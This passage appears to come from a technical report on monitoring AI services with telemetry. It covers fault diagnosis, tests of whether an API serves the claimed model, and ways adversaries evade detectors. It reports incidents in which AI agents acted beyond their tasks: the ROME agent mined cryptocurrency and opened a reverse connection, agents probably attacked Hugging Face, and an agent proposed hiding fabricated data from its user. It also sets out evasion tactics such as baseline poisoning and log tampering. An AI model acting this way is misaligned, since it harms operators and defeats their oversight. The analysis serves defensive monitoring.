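| | All instances slow together | A release, a shared network fault, longer prompts |
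| 5. Match times with task and tool records | Unusual network traffic coincides with one job or one agent's actions | A faulty job, an agent exceeding its task, an intruder |
| 6. Test the outputs directly | Volume and speed stay the same, but answers differ from a stored reference | Wrong model version, lower numerical precision, a bug in text generation, edited instructions |

For the third step, the investigator can split computing use into three factors:

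busy processor time = requests × tokens per request × processor time per token

If processor busy time is 20% higher than in the same hour last week, requests are up 5%, and tokens per request haven't changed, then processor time per token has risen by about 14% (1.20/1.05). Comparing the same hour matters because processors handle requests less efficiently when few arrive, as on weekday nights at Ant Group.

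Comparing instances with each other requires less stationarity than comparing one instance with its past. Suppose ten instances average 30 milliseconds per output token. Changes in traffic move all ten together with a standard deviation of 3 milliseconds, and each also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond. If one instance slows by 3 milliseconds, the change is less than one standard deviation of its own latency, but 2.8 standard deviations of the difference between its latency and the average of the other nine. Subtracting that average removes the effect of traffic, whether or not traffic is stationary.

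However, this only works if the instances receive similar requests, and it can't detect a fault that they all share.

### A slow processor that looked normal

Language models usually run on GPUs, which can slow down without any change in the measurements that operators most often collect. In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) served four copies of a model, each with its own GPU, at a constant five requests a second. They then caused 120 faults in three of the copies, one at a time and for a minute each. The faults were of four kinds, with 30 of each.

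The researchers tested 24 methods for finding the source of a fault, including random guessing. Each method received data from the five minutes before the fault and the minute during it, along with the time the fault began. It then ranked six components by how likely each was to be the cause. Because the methods were given the start time, the test didn't measure whether they could detect a fault.

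The table shows how often three of the methods, and random guessing, ranked the faulty component first.

| Method | Processor (CPU) overload | Memory leak | Network delay | GPU throttling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSigma | 100% | 70% | 93% | 17% |
| CIRCA | 40% | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| Granger-RW | 33% | 33% | 33% | 37% |
| Random guessing | 17% | 10% | 30% | 23% |

NSigma ranks components by how many standard deviations their measurements have moved, a measure similar to the residuals in earlier sections. It did very well on CPU and network faults but no better than chance on throttled GPUs. The highest score for throttling was 37%, only slightly above the one third that a method would get by picking the same copy every time.

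The researchers throttled a GPU by cutting its power limit from 300 to 150 watts. Token generation and responses slowed, but utilisation and memory use stayed the same. Utilisation usually measures the share of time in which a GPU is doing any work, so a GPU running at half speed can still appear fully busy. The service also reserves GPU memory in advance, so memory use doesn't depend on speed.

The methods also received the latency of each component, but this evidently wasn't enough. Scheinert and colleagues left out measurements specific to language models, such as token timings, because these don't generalise to other software. The result is therefore better evidence of inadequate data than of inadequate methods. Real faults may also last longer than a minute or occur together.

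Slow responses also tend to show up away from the fault. Of six methods the researchers examined more closely, five regularly placed the fault in the gateway, which receives incoming requests and passes them on. Queues can build up there no matter which copy is slow. The sixth tended to place the fault in another component that helps distribute requests.

### Which measurements to collect

The throttling experiment suggests that an operator should record at least the following for each instance.

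| Measurement | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|
| Time per output token | A slow machine from longer answers |
| Power draw and clock speed | A throttled GPU from one working normally |
| Queue length and waiting time | Too little capacity from slow processing |
| Restarts and failed model loads | A crash from a quiet period |
| Model version and settings | A planned change from an unexplained one |
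| Outbound network connections | The service's own work from other activity |

The waiting time needs its own field because time to first token, a familiar metric, can leave it out. In a further experiment, Scheinert and colleagues' system automatically restarted a faulty copy. Capacity was lower during the restart, but the recorded time to first token didn't show it, probably because the serving software started the clock only when a request left the queue and processing began.

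Other measurements can appear to improve during a fault. When one copy ran out of memory and crashed, the service processed prompt tokens faster because the remaining copies handled requests in larger batches, but individual requests took longer.

Numerical measurements also miss some faults that appear in event logs or in traces, which follow a request from one component to the next. *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines all three types of data and raises an alarm if any of them looks abnormal. This can catch faults that appear in only one type, but the false alarms from all three add up. If each type gives a false alarm in 1% of intervals, independently of the others, nearly 3% of intervals have at least one.

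### Cryptocurrency mining during the training of ROME

*Let It Flow* (December 2025), by the team that developed the open-source AI agent ROME, describes a case in which the fifth step identified the source. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

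The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, perhaps a mistake in the network settings or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. Staff then compared the firewall's timestamps with system telemetry and records of the agent's training. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself, although its tasks neither asked for them nor required them.

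Staff also found that the agent had diverted GPU capacity to mine cryptocurrency. In another instance, it had opened a connection through which an outsider could have reached the server.

A match in timing is weaker evidence when the matching activity is common. Suppose agents run code 20% of the time and ten firewall alerts all fall within those periods. If the alerts were unrelated to the agents, the chance of this would be about one in ten million. On a cluster where some agent is running code 90% of the time, the chance would be 35%. The investigator would then have to match the server and the network destination as well as the time.

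This happened during training, and the alarm came from a security rule rather than a fitted baseline. A rule that forbids a connection doesn't depend on stationarity, because it applies however often the connection occurred in the past, but it detects only what someone thought to forbid.

A baseline for GPU use would have had difficulty detecting the mining. According to *Let It Flow*, GPU demand normally peaked after each model update and then fell until only a few slow tasks remained. Mining during a quiet phase could therefore have kept utilisation within its usual range. A baseline for GPU work per completed task, set separately for each training phase, would have had a better chance of detecting it.

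OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes a later incident that came to light outside OpenAI. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an attack, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

### Worse answers at the same volume

Some faults lower the quality of answers without changing the number of requests or tokens. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025.

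| Bug | Start | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer prompts | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Answers in English occasionally contained Thai or Chinese characters, and code contained obvious errors | 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next token | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model |

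The routing bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

Users began to complain in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from ordinary variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them to that day's routing change. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read.

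Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Small samples can also hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a model answers 90% of test questions correctly, and a bug lowers this to 80% for the requests it affects. If the bug affects 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy falls by 0.08 percentage points, and a test would need nearly 1.3 million questions for that drop to equal three standard errors. If it affects 16%, about 3,200 questions are enough. The test questions also have to go through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

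Telemetry might have revealed the routing bug much sooner than its effect on quality did. The log record described at the start includes prompt length and serving instance. If short prompts had never gone to the long-prompt servers before, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have produced 8 unexpected records in every 1,000 requests. Total volume didn't change, so an operator would need to count requests for each combination of prompt length and server group to detect this.

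The incident also affects which data can serve as a reference. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public status page for the incident, marked it as resolved on 17 September. The postmortem says only that the routing fix had fully reached Amazon Bedrock by 18 September. A frozen reference fitted to Bedrock outputs should therefore use data from after 18 September.

### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

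Customers cannot inspect a provider's servers, but they can compare the answers they receive with earlier answers or with those of a trusted copy. This applies the idea of comparing two windows of request counts to text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an influential version with three steps:

1. Send the same prompts to the reference and to the API, several times each.
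2. For pairs of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
3. Check whether pairs from the same source agree more often than pairs from different sources.

Write y and y′ for two answers from the reference, z and z′ for two from the API, and k for the number of matching positions. The distance between the two sources is

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

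MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, and E for an average. Suppose pairs from the same source match at 12 positions on average and mixed pairs at 10. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 10, or 4. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the distance is at least 4.

The test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt. The differences included watermarks and quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits to save money. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 of them differed from the original model's.

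A difference doesn't prove that a provider has swapped the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, and attributed them to different serving software. It also found that for smaller models the test usually detected quantisation only about 5% of the time, no better than the false-positive rate Gao and colleagues allowed.

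Later tests are cheaper and more sensitive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" and requested one token of output, along with the logarithms of the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because other requests processed at the same time affect the arithmetic, so the test compares averages. At one commercial model's prices, hourly tests would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

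The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They flagged a change only if the average difference in log probability was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, but no provider confirmed any of them. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details, and two didn't reply.

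The rule was deliberately cautious. A difference of 1.0 means probabilities changed by an average factor of about 2.7. In the laboratory, the same statistic could detect a single step of additional training. Like other comparisons of adjacent windows, the rule can miss a gradual change. Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM as an alternative.

Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a method that detects changes without them. It searches for prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely next token, because a tiny change in the model can break the tie.

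How much a small update changes a model's choices depends on temperature, which controls how random those choices are. A model gives each token a score, z, and chooses it with a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose two tokens are tied at 50% each, and an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises to 50.25%, a change that would take well over 100,000 answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, which a handful of answers would reveal. If one token had been clearly ahead before the update, there would have been no visible difference.

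To find suitable prompts, B3IT sends each random input three times at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different answers. If two tokens are exactly tied, three tries have a 75% chance of producing both. This stage took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the services tested. The method cost about a thirtieth as much as comparable tests that use only text.

Partial substitution is harder to detect because only some requests go to the wrong model. At the 0.8% rate of Anthropic's routing bug, a test with 250 independent requests includes two affected requests on average and has a 13% chance of including none. If the tester sends all 250 in one conversation, they may all go to the same unaffected server. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which examines intermediaries that forward requests to models, distinguishes complete substitution from a mixture and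 tries to estimate the mixture's proportions.

Some recent tests also try to identify which model is being served. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the distribution of single-token answers, such as the numbers a model gives most often when asked for a random one. But no test is equally sensitive to every change. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that every one of its prompts could be used to detect reduced precision in a model with 4 billion parameters, while for smaller models detection depended on the prompt.

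### What telemetry cannot show about intent

The same change can be an accident or sabotage. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered instructions on the social network X three times. Chauvin and colleagues note that two incidents were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A test of Grok's outputs could have shown when each change began, but not whether an employee had made it on purpose.

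A throttled GPU is equally ambiguous. Telemetry can identify the machine and the minute in which its power limit fell to 150 watts. An administrator may have been saving electricity, an automatic script may have applied the wrong setting, or somebody may have wanted to slow the service down. Records of changes to the setting identify the account that was used. Investigators need interviews and access records to find out whether the account's owner acted deliberately or somebody else had the password.

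When an AI agent caused the change, its own explanation isn't sufficient evidence. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) cite a case where OpenAI saw an agent in training propose to invent missing data and hide this from the user. They recommend recording tool calls outside the agent's control. After each call, their software signs a digital fingerprint of the record so far and sends it to the user, so later alterations can be detected.

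With a record like this, an investigator can establish which tool call opened a connection and when. To find out why the agent made the call, the investigator also has to examine the agent's instructions and training, and who had access to them. Even then, the reason may remain uncertain.

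## What an adversary can hide, and how to limit it

Most changes in usage, such as those caused by a processor failure or a customer's product launch, do not depend on the alarm rule. An adversary, however, can choose how much activity to add, when to add it and how many accounts to divide it among, and can adjust those choices after the operator changes the threshold. Some faults are easy to detect because they are large, but an adversary who understands the monitoring will avoid large changes.

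The Alan Turing Institute's catalogue entry lists hiding within normal traffic as a limitation of monitoring, but does not estimate how much an adversary could hide this way. This is one of four broad classes of evasion, each with its own defences.

| Class | Why an alarm may not sound | Main defences | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying within normal variation | Every residual is small | CUSUM, hard caps | Slow detection, blocked growth |
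| Dividing activity among accounts | No single account changes much | Pooling linked accounts | Less privacy, sensitivity to shared shocks |
| Shifting the baseline slowly | The baseline absorbs the activity | Frozen reference, robust fitting, reviewed updates | Staff time, an older baseline |
| Tampering with logs | The activity is missing from the data | Logs the monitored system cannot alter, independent signals | Storage, extra measurements |

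### Why detection rates mislead

Researchers often evaluate a detector by the share of attacks it catches. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) explain why this measure fails against an adversary who adapts. They studied the computers that run pumps, valves and generators, systems in which a baseline can use physics to predict sensor readings. In a room-sized water treatment plant, a simple linear model combined with CUSUM caught all the attacks they tried at first.

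They then assumed an adversary who knew the model, the alarm rule and the threshold, and always stayed below the threshold. Against a linear model, this adversary needed less than three minutes to make the water acidic enough to damage the plant's filters. The most detailed nonlinear model increased that time to more than five minutes. The detection rate was 0% for both models by definition, so it could not be used to compare them.

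Urbina and colleagues therefore measure the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause, and plot it against the expected time between false alarms. A good detector allows little deviation for a given rate of false alarms. In one experiment, the adversary tried to make a water tank overflow. A rule that used only the latest reading prevented this only with a threshold so low that false alarms were frequent. CUSUM prevented it with one false alarm about every 170 minutes. (That figure is rough, because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, enough for about three false alarms.)

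For the invented API key, the fixed limit was 4.6 standard deviations and the CUSUM threshold was 11.2, both set to give one false alarm a day across 10,000 keys. An adversary who could see the owner's usage as it arrived and adjust to it perfectly could hide an average of about 727 extra requests an hour from the fixed limit, or 523,000 in a 30-day month. With CUSUM, the adversary could hide about 1,770 requests once and 79 an hour after that, or about 59,000 in the month. These figures are upper bounds, because real thieves can't predict the owner's usage this well.

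### The exposure calculation

A more realistic adversary adds a steady amount of traffic without knowing what the owner will do next. The operator's exposure is the most activity that could pass before an alarm is expected. The delay bound given earlier provides a first-order estimate, meaning one that becomes accurate only as false alarms become very rare. For a rise of δ standard deviations, the delay is 2 log(A)/δ², where A is the average run length. Multiplying by the extra requests per hour, δ × 158, gives

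exposure ≈ 2 × 158 × log(A) / δ

For the earlier budget of one false alarm a day, A is 240,000 hours and log(A) is 12.4.

| Rise, in standard deviations | Extra requests an hour | Expected delay | Extra requests before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158 | 25 hours | 3,900 |
| 0.5 | 79 | 99 hours | 7,800 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 620 hours | 19,600 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 2,480 hours | 39,100 |

A slower theft takes longer to detect and yields more in total, so exposure is only meaningful for a stated period. Over 30 days, exposure is greatest at about 29 extra requests an hour, a rate that takes an expected 30 days to detect. It totals about 21,000 requests, or 3% of the key's normal traffic. Over a year, exposure is greatest at about 8 extra requests an hour and totals about 74,000 requests, less than 1% of normal traffic.

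The calculation assumes independent residuals, a perfectly known baseline and an alarm rule designed for the actual rise. Each assumption can fail:

- An autocorrelation of 0.5 triples the long-run variance, so detecting a rise of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 1,860 hours instead of 620.
- An average fitted to eight weeks of independent hours has a standard error of about 4 requests, half of the 8 in the one-year case. Ordinary growth of 50 requests an hour each month would hide such a theft completely.
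- The CUSUM from the earlier section, designed for a rise of one standard deviation, would take about 9,300 hours to detect a rise of 0.2, which is more than a year. A CUSUM designed for the smaller rise would take about 410 hours according to Siegmund's approximation, so the operator should run at least two.

### Pooling linked accounts

Suppose an adversary adds 32 requests an hour to each of 100 keys, and the operator has evidence that links the keys. Each key's residual rises by 0.2 on average, so the sum of the residuals rises by 20. If the residuals are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 10. The sum therefore rises by 2 standard deviations, and the first-order delay falls from 620 hours to about 6.

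If the operator acts on each key only after its own alarm, nearly 2 million extra requests can pass in total. The pooled alarm reduces this to about 20,000. The first of the 100 separate alarms would usually come well before 620 hours, but it would identify only one key. Siegmund's approximation gives delays of about 410 hours for separate alarms and 6.4 hours for the pooled alarm, so pooling makes detection about 64 times as fast, not 100 times as under the first-order formula.

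Shared shocks weaken this gain. If the residuals of any two keys in the same hour have a correlation of ρ, the average residual of n keys has a variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

Only the second term shrinks as the pool grows.

| Correlation between keys | First-order delay with 100 pooled keys |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 hours |
| 0.01 | 12 hours |
| 0.1 | 68 hours |
| 0.5 | 313 hours |

With a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of keys would only reduce the delay to 62 hours. A product launch can also cause a problem because its effect lasts. If a new model leads 100 honest customers to send 32 more requests an hour each, the pooled count looks exactly as it would during the theft. Lu and colleagues, whose method combines evidence from many series, assume that the series are independent once the times of their changes are known. Shocks like these would violate that assumption.

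As with a slow serving instance, the operator can remove much of the shared variation by subtracting an average, here the average residual of similar accounts that have no known link to the group. With 1,000 such accounts and a correlation of 0.1, the delay returns to about 6 hours. This works only if the launch affects both groups equally, and it may not if the linked accounts all use the new model and the others don't.

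Pooling also dilutes a change in a single key's usage. If one key's usage rises by one standard deviation, an alarm on that key takes about 25 hours to fire, but an alarm on a pool of 100 keys takes about 2,480 hours. The operator therefore needs alarms on both individual keys and pools.

The links between keys have to come from evidence other than the volumes the alarm tests, such as a shared payment card. In any normal hour, the 100 keys with the highest residuals out of 10,000 have an average residual of about 2.7. An operator who pooled those keys because they were busy would get a combined residual of about 27 even with no misuse. Collecting evidence of links raises the privacy concerns described in the section on misuse.

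### Keeping an adversary's traffic out of the baseline

Pooling and CUSUM both depend on the baseline, which an adversary may be able to influence. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector for backbone networks, the main routes that carry internet traffic. The detector used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the joint variation in many series. Because traffic changes over time, operators would refit the detector regularly, for example every week.

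Moderate amounts of extra traffic during the fitting period made the detector perform almost as badly as random guessing. Contamination that grew gradually over several weeks worked as well with much less extra traffic. As a defence, Rubinstein and colleagues looked for patterns that maximise the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median) instead of the variance. They also set the threshold using a distribution with longer tails than a bell curve. Contamination had little effect on this detector, and without contamination its error rates were close to the original's. The tests used data from a single research network, Abilene.

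Robust fitting limits the effect of large changes to a few hours, but not of small changes to every hour. In the earlier example of the invented key, a thief who added 2,000 requests to 10% of hours moved the median from 1,000 to 1,022. Adding 20,000 to the same hours would have moved it no further. But adding 32 requests to every hour would move the median by 32, as much as the mean. Robust fitting is also less efficient on clean data. With bell-shaped counts, a median needs about 57% more observations than a mean to be equally precise.

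An operator who updates the baseline continually also needs a limit on how far contaminated data can move it. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, derived one for a detector that keeps the average of recent normal data and rejects any point more than a fixed distance, or radius, from it. They assumed that the adversary knows how the detector works. If the adversary controls a share ν of the data and the detector accepts all honest points, the average can't move by more than the following distance, in expectation, however long the attack lasts:

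ν/(1 − ν) radii

The maximum is about 0.05 radii for an attacker who controls 5% of the data, and a full radius for one who controls half. In tests with ten days of web traffic from a research institute and 20 known attacks, an attacker needed to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to make the detector accept an attack. The theory predicted about 15% for the most demanding attack. In a simulation, that attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

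This result offers little protection to a single API key. Each data point is an hourly count, so a thief who uses the key every hour affects every point, and ν is 1. The bound is more useful for a baseline shared by many customers. Suppose the operator updates the baseline with one count per account and rejects counts more than 474 requests from the average. If 5% of the accounts are fraudulent, they can raise the average by at most 25 requests an hour. If half are fraudulent, the limit is 474.

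Kloft and Laskov do not consider it enough to limit the adversary's share of the data. As the average moves towards the adversary's data, more honest points fall outside the radius. They therefore also propose monitoring false alarms and stopping updates when these become too frequent. In their experiments, the detector normally rejected 0.1% of honest points, and 0.5% was a reasonable threshold for stopping updates. They suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate.

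However, a legitimate launch also causes false alarms, which stop the updates just when the baseline has to change. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the new data, as in the reviewed reset described earlier. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a thesis from Purdue University, proposes estimating the minimum number of contaminating samples an adversary would need to succeed. An operator could use this estimate to decide how much review each baseline needs.

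### Hard caps

Some defences limit the harm from an attack without detecting it. In a simulated power grid, Urbina and colleagues gave the adversary undetected control of equipment that regulates the grid's frequency. The frequency stayed away from its 60-hertz target when the controller responded only to the current error, but returned to it when the controller also added up past errors, although the temporary deviation could still be large.

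A hard cap on usage also limits misuse even if nobody notices it. If the invented key can send at most 1,500 requests an hour, a thief can add at most about 500 an hour on average, or 360,000 in 30 days. A daily cap of 28,500 requests reduces the monthly maximum to 135,000. Both limits are well above the exposure of 21,000 under CUSUM, but they don't depend on independent residuals, a correct baseline or a prompt investigation.

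Caps can be strict over long periods because random variation averages out. With the daily standard deviation of 1,490 calculated earlier for correlated hours, normal usage would reach the daily cap only about once every two years, but a successful product launch could reach it on the first morning. So the operator should let customers raise the cap quickly, but require a credential other than the API key, since a thief may have the key.

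A cap per account doesn't limit an adversary who can open more accounts. On the busiest day of the distillation campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, accounts averaged about 860 requests, far below a cap that would suit an ordinary business. Caps on groups of linked accounts, and identity checks before an account can increase its usage, make it harder to split activity across accounts.

Operators can also cap a key's request rate temporarily and automatically after an alarm. Urbina and colleagues argue that an automatic response must be safe even if the alarm is false. Capping a suspicious key at 1,200 requests an hour would delay some of an honest customer's requests, whereas disabling the key could take the customer's whole product offline.

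### Logs and independent signals

Comparing data with a baseline cannot reveal activity that is missing from the data. An intruder or AI agent that controls the computer writing the log may be able to delete records or stop the computer from writing them. The operator should therefore send each record promptly to a separate system, where the monitored system can add records but not change them.

The separate system can also add a digital fingerprint to each record, like those described earlier for AI agents' tool calls. If it calculates each fingerprint from the record and the previous fingerprint, altering one record invalidates every fingerprint after it. If the gateway also numbers each request, a missing record leaves a gap. Neither measure guarantees that a record was true when it was written.

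False reports are easier to detect when another measurement covers the same events. In one test at the water treatment plant, a pump kept running while reporting that it was off. CUSUM detected this because a separate sensor measured the water's acidity. Rubinstein and colleagues similarly point out that false traffic reports from one router could conflict with those from neighbouring sites.

The operator of an AI service can compare the number of requests at the gateway with the number the serving instances process. If the difference between these counts normally has a standard deviation of 10 requests an hour, hiding 32 requests an hour from the gateway's log shifts it by 3.2 standard deviations, and the first-order detection delay is about two and a half hours. The comparison is this sensitive because ordinary changes in usage affect both counts equally. For the same reason, it can't detect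 a stolen key when both systems record the thief's requests correctly.

Urbina and colleagues also tested related signals on data from a large American water facility and found 4,310 significantly correlated pairs. An undetected adversary could cause less deviation when the model used a correlated pair than when it used one signal. That result assumes the adversary controls only one of the two signals. An adversary who controls every sensor and device can keep the residuals at zero while moving the system into any state. Two counts that the same administrator can edit are therefore not independent for security purposes.

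Keeping more records has drawbacks. According to the Alan Turing Institute's entry, query logs for a busy service could reach petabytes, and real-time analysis can add 5 to 20 milliseconds to each request, although the entry cites no source for either figure. Permanent logs can also conflict with a customer's right to have personal data deleted. To allow deletion, the operator can keep personal details in a separate, erasable store and make only the fingerprints permanent.

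### Does a capable adversary make telemetry useless?

An adversary who knows the alarm threshold can stay below it, and lowering the threshold only reduces how much the adversary can do undetected. An operator who treats the absence of alarms as proof of safety may be worse off than one who knows they have no alarm. Skilled adversaries are often the most dangerous, so a system that catches only careless ones could miss most of the harm.

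Staying undetected limits how many requests an adversary can add to each key. At 32 extra requests an hour, an adversary would need more than 2,000 keys like the one in the invented example, all in constant use, to match the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba between May and July 2026. Each additional key costs money or effort and creates another possible link to the rest. If a stolen request is worth one cent, 21,000 requests a month are worth $210, so stealing a key and keeping it in use for a month is profitable only if it costs less than $210.

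Uncertainty further limits what an adversary can hide. Urbina and colleagues expect adversaries to leave a safety margin when they can't predict a system's behaviour exactly, and a thief usually doesn't know how many requests the owner will send in the next hour. Keeping thresholds secret can widen that margin. But an insider may know the thresholds, so the operator shouldn't reduce the exposure estimate because of their secrecy.

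This reply is convincing when harm grows with volume, as with bulk copying or theft of computing power, but weak when a few requests are enough to cause harm. A single answer could contain the missing step in a cyberattack, and one of the proxy customers described earlier needed only about an hour for a grant application on orthopoxviruses. At 32 requests an hour, such a customer would finish long before any volume alarm went off. An operator worried about such harm needs controls on content and access, whatever the exposure in requests.

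## Testing a detector before relying on it

An operator can measure a detector's false alarms and detection delays on the service's own logs instead of relying on formulas for them. The operator first replays later weeks of normal usage through the detector, then adds artificial changes to those weeks, and finally runs the detector on live data without acting on its alarms.

### Replaying later weeks

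The operator fits the baseline to one period, sets the threshold on the next and counts false alarms in a third. The periods could last eight, four and eight weeks. The third should include a product launch, because a detector that raises few alarms in ordinary weeks may raise hundreds when customers try a new model. If it doesn't include one, the operator can also replay the logs from an earlier launch.

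In *LLM-Assisted Logic Rule Learning*, Zhang and Jain (2026) tested detectors for stock problems with individual products at Amazon. They moved a 53-week window forward one week at a time and evaluated the detectors on five successive weeks. In the third week, a holiday caused demand spikes, and the scores of two models trained on labelled examples dropped, while a set of explicit rules held up. A test that stopped after two weeks would not have shown the drop.

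A replay also needs enough data to measure a rare event. Eight weeks of logs from 10,000 keys contain 13.4 million hourly counts, and a budget of one false alarm a day allows 56 over that period. If false alarms are independent, the replay would usually produce between 41 and 71, so the operator would know the rate to within about a quarter. A single key's history is far too short for this test. The operator should also list the false alarms by day and by key, because the average could meet the budget even if 40 of the 56 came on launch day, which would be more than the staff could handle.

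Analysts in other areas of machine learning often split their data at random, for example 80% for training and 20% for testing. With time series, this leaks information from the future, because 64% of test hours would have both neighbouring hours in the training data. If the correlation between neighbouring hours is 0.6, a model given both neighbours can predict a count on the invented API key with an error of about 108 requests (one standard deviation). In live use, the model has only past hours to work from, and the error is 126. Limits based on the smaller figure would cause nearly four times as many false alarms as intended.

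The leak is worse if usage changes permanently. If a launch raises the key's average from 1,000 to 3,000 requests, a random split puts hours from after the launch into the training data, so the model appears to handle a change that was already in its training data. Splitting by date prevents this, but the operator also has to exclude anything else that nobody knew at the time, such as a launch date that the company announced a week later.

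### Inserting changes of known size

Replaying normal weeks measures false alarms but not detection. There are usually too few confirmed thefts to measure detection, so the operator has to create examples. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, describe a way to make them realistic. In recordings of the force of each foot from a person with an uneven walk, they replaced one right step with a left step. The result looked natural, but nine out of ten volunteers could still find the anomaly by eye. An operator can do something similar by adding part of another customer's real traffic to a key. This preserves bursts and a daily rhythm, which adding exactly 158 requests every hour would not.

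The test should include several shapes of change. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) inserted frozen readings, constant offsets and growing deviations into simulated spacecraft telemetry. All three have counterparts in usage logs, and a short burst is a useful fourth shape to include.

| Shape | Example on the invented key | What it imitates |
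|---|---|---|
| Frozen value | Exactly 1,000 requests in every hour | A log collector that repeats its last value |
| Constant offset | 158 extra requests an hour for a week | Steady use of a stolen key |
| Growing deviation | One more extra request each hour for four weeks | A theft that grows slowly |
| Burst | 2,000 extra requests in one hour | Hurried copying of outputs |

The operator should insert these changes into the raw records, before the baseline processes them. An adaptive baseline can then absorb the change, as it would in practice, and rate limits can cut it off. Start times should be random and include nights, weekends and launch weeks.

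After many insertions, the operator can plot the probability of detection against the size of the change. The table gives approximate values for a CUSUM with a threshold of 11.2 and a fixed limit of 4.6 standard deviations. Each rule produces one false alarm a day across 10,000 keys. The values assume independent, normally distributed residuals, so a replay on real logs would show how far the detector falls short of them.

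| Extra requests an hour | CUSUM, change lasts a day | CUSUM, change lasts a week | Fixed limit, a day | Fixed limit, a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 32 | Under 1% | 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 79 | 2% | 67% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 158 | 60% | Nearly 100% | Under 1% | 3% |
| 316 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 11% | 54% |
| 474 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 74% | Nearly 100% |

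The table includes a row for zero extra requests because a false alarm can coincide with an inserted change and be counted as a detection. The looser fixed limit of three standard deviations gives at least one false alarm in 36% of weeks, so it would appear to detect 36% of week-long changes that added no requests.

Detection delay is also easy to misstate. Suppose usage rises by 158 requests an hour for a week. A rule with the fixed limit of 4.6 detects only 3% of such changes, with an average delay of about three and a half days among those it detects. If the increase were permanent, the expected delay would be about nine months. The operator should therefore report each delay together with the share of changes that the rule missed.

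With 400 insertions of one size, the estimated detection probability has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points if the insertions are spread over many keys. It is also better for someone other than the detector's developers to choose the changes, since developers tend to test for changes they already had in mind.

### A trial run and its records

In the last stage, the detector runs on live data for several weeks alongside the existing alarms. Staff investigate its alarms but don't let it cap or block accounts. The live run exposes problems that a replay cannot, such as logs that arrive late or investigations that take a whole day.

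Staff should record an outcome for every alarm: misuse, a fault, a launch or ordinary growth, a logging error, or unresolved. Without the unresolved category, operators can make a detector look better by counting those alarms as successes, or worse by counting them as false alarms.

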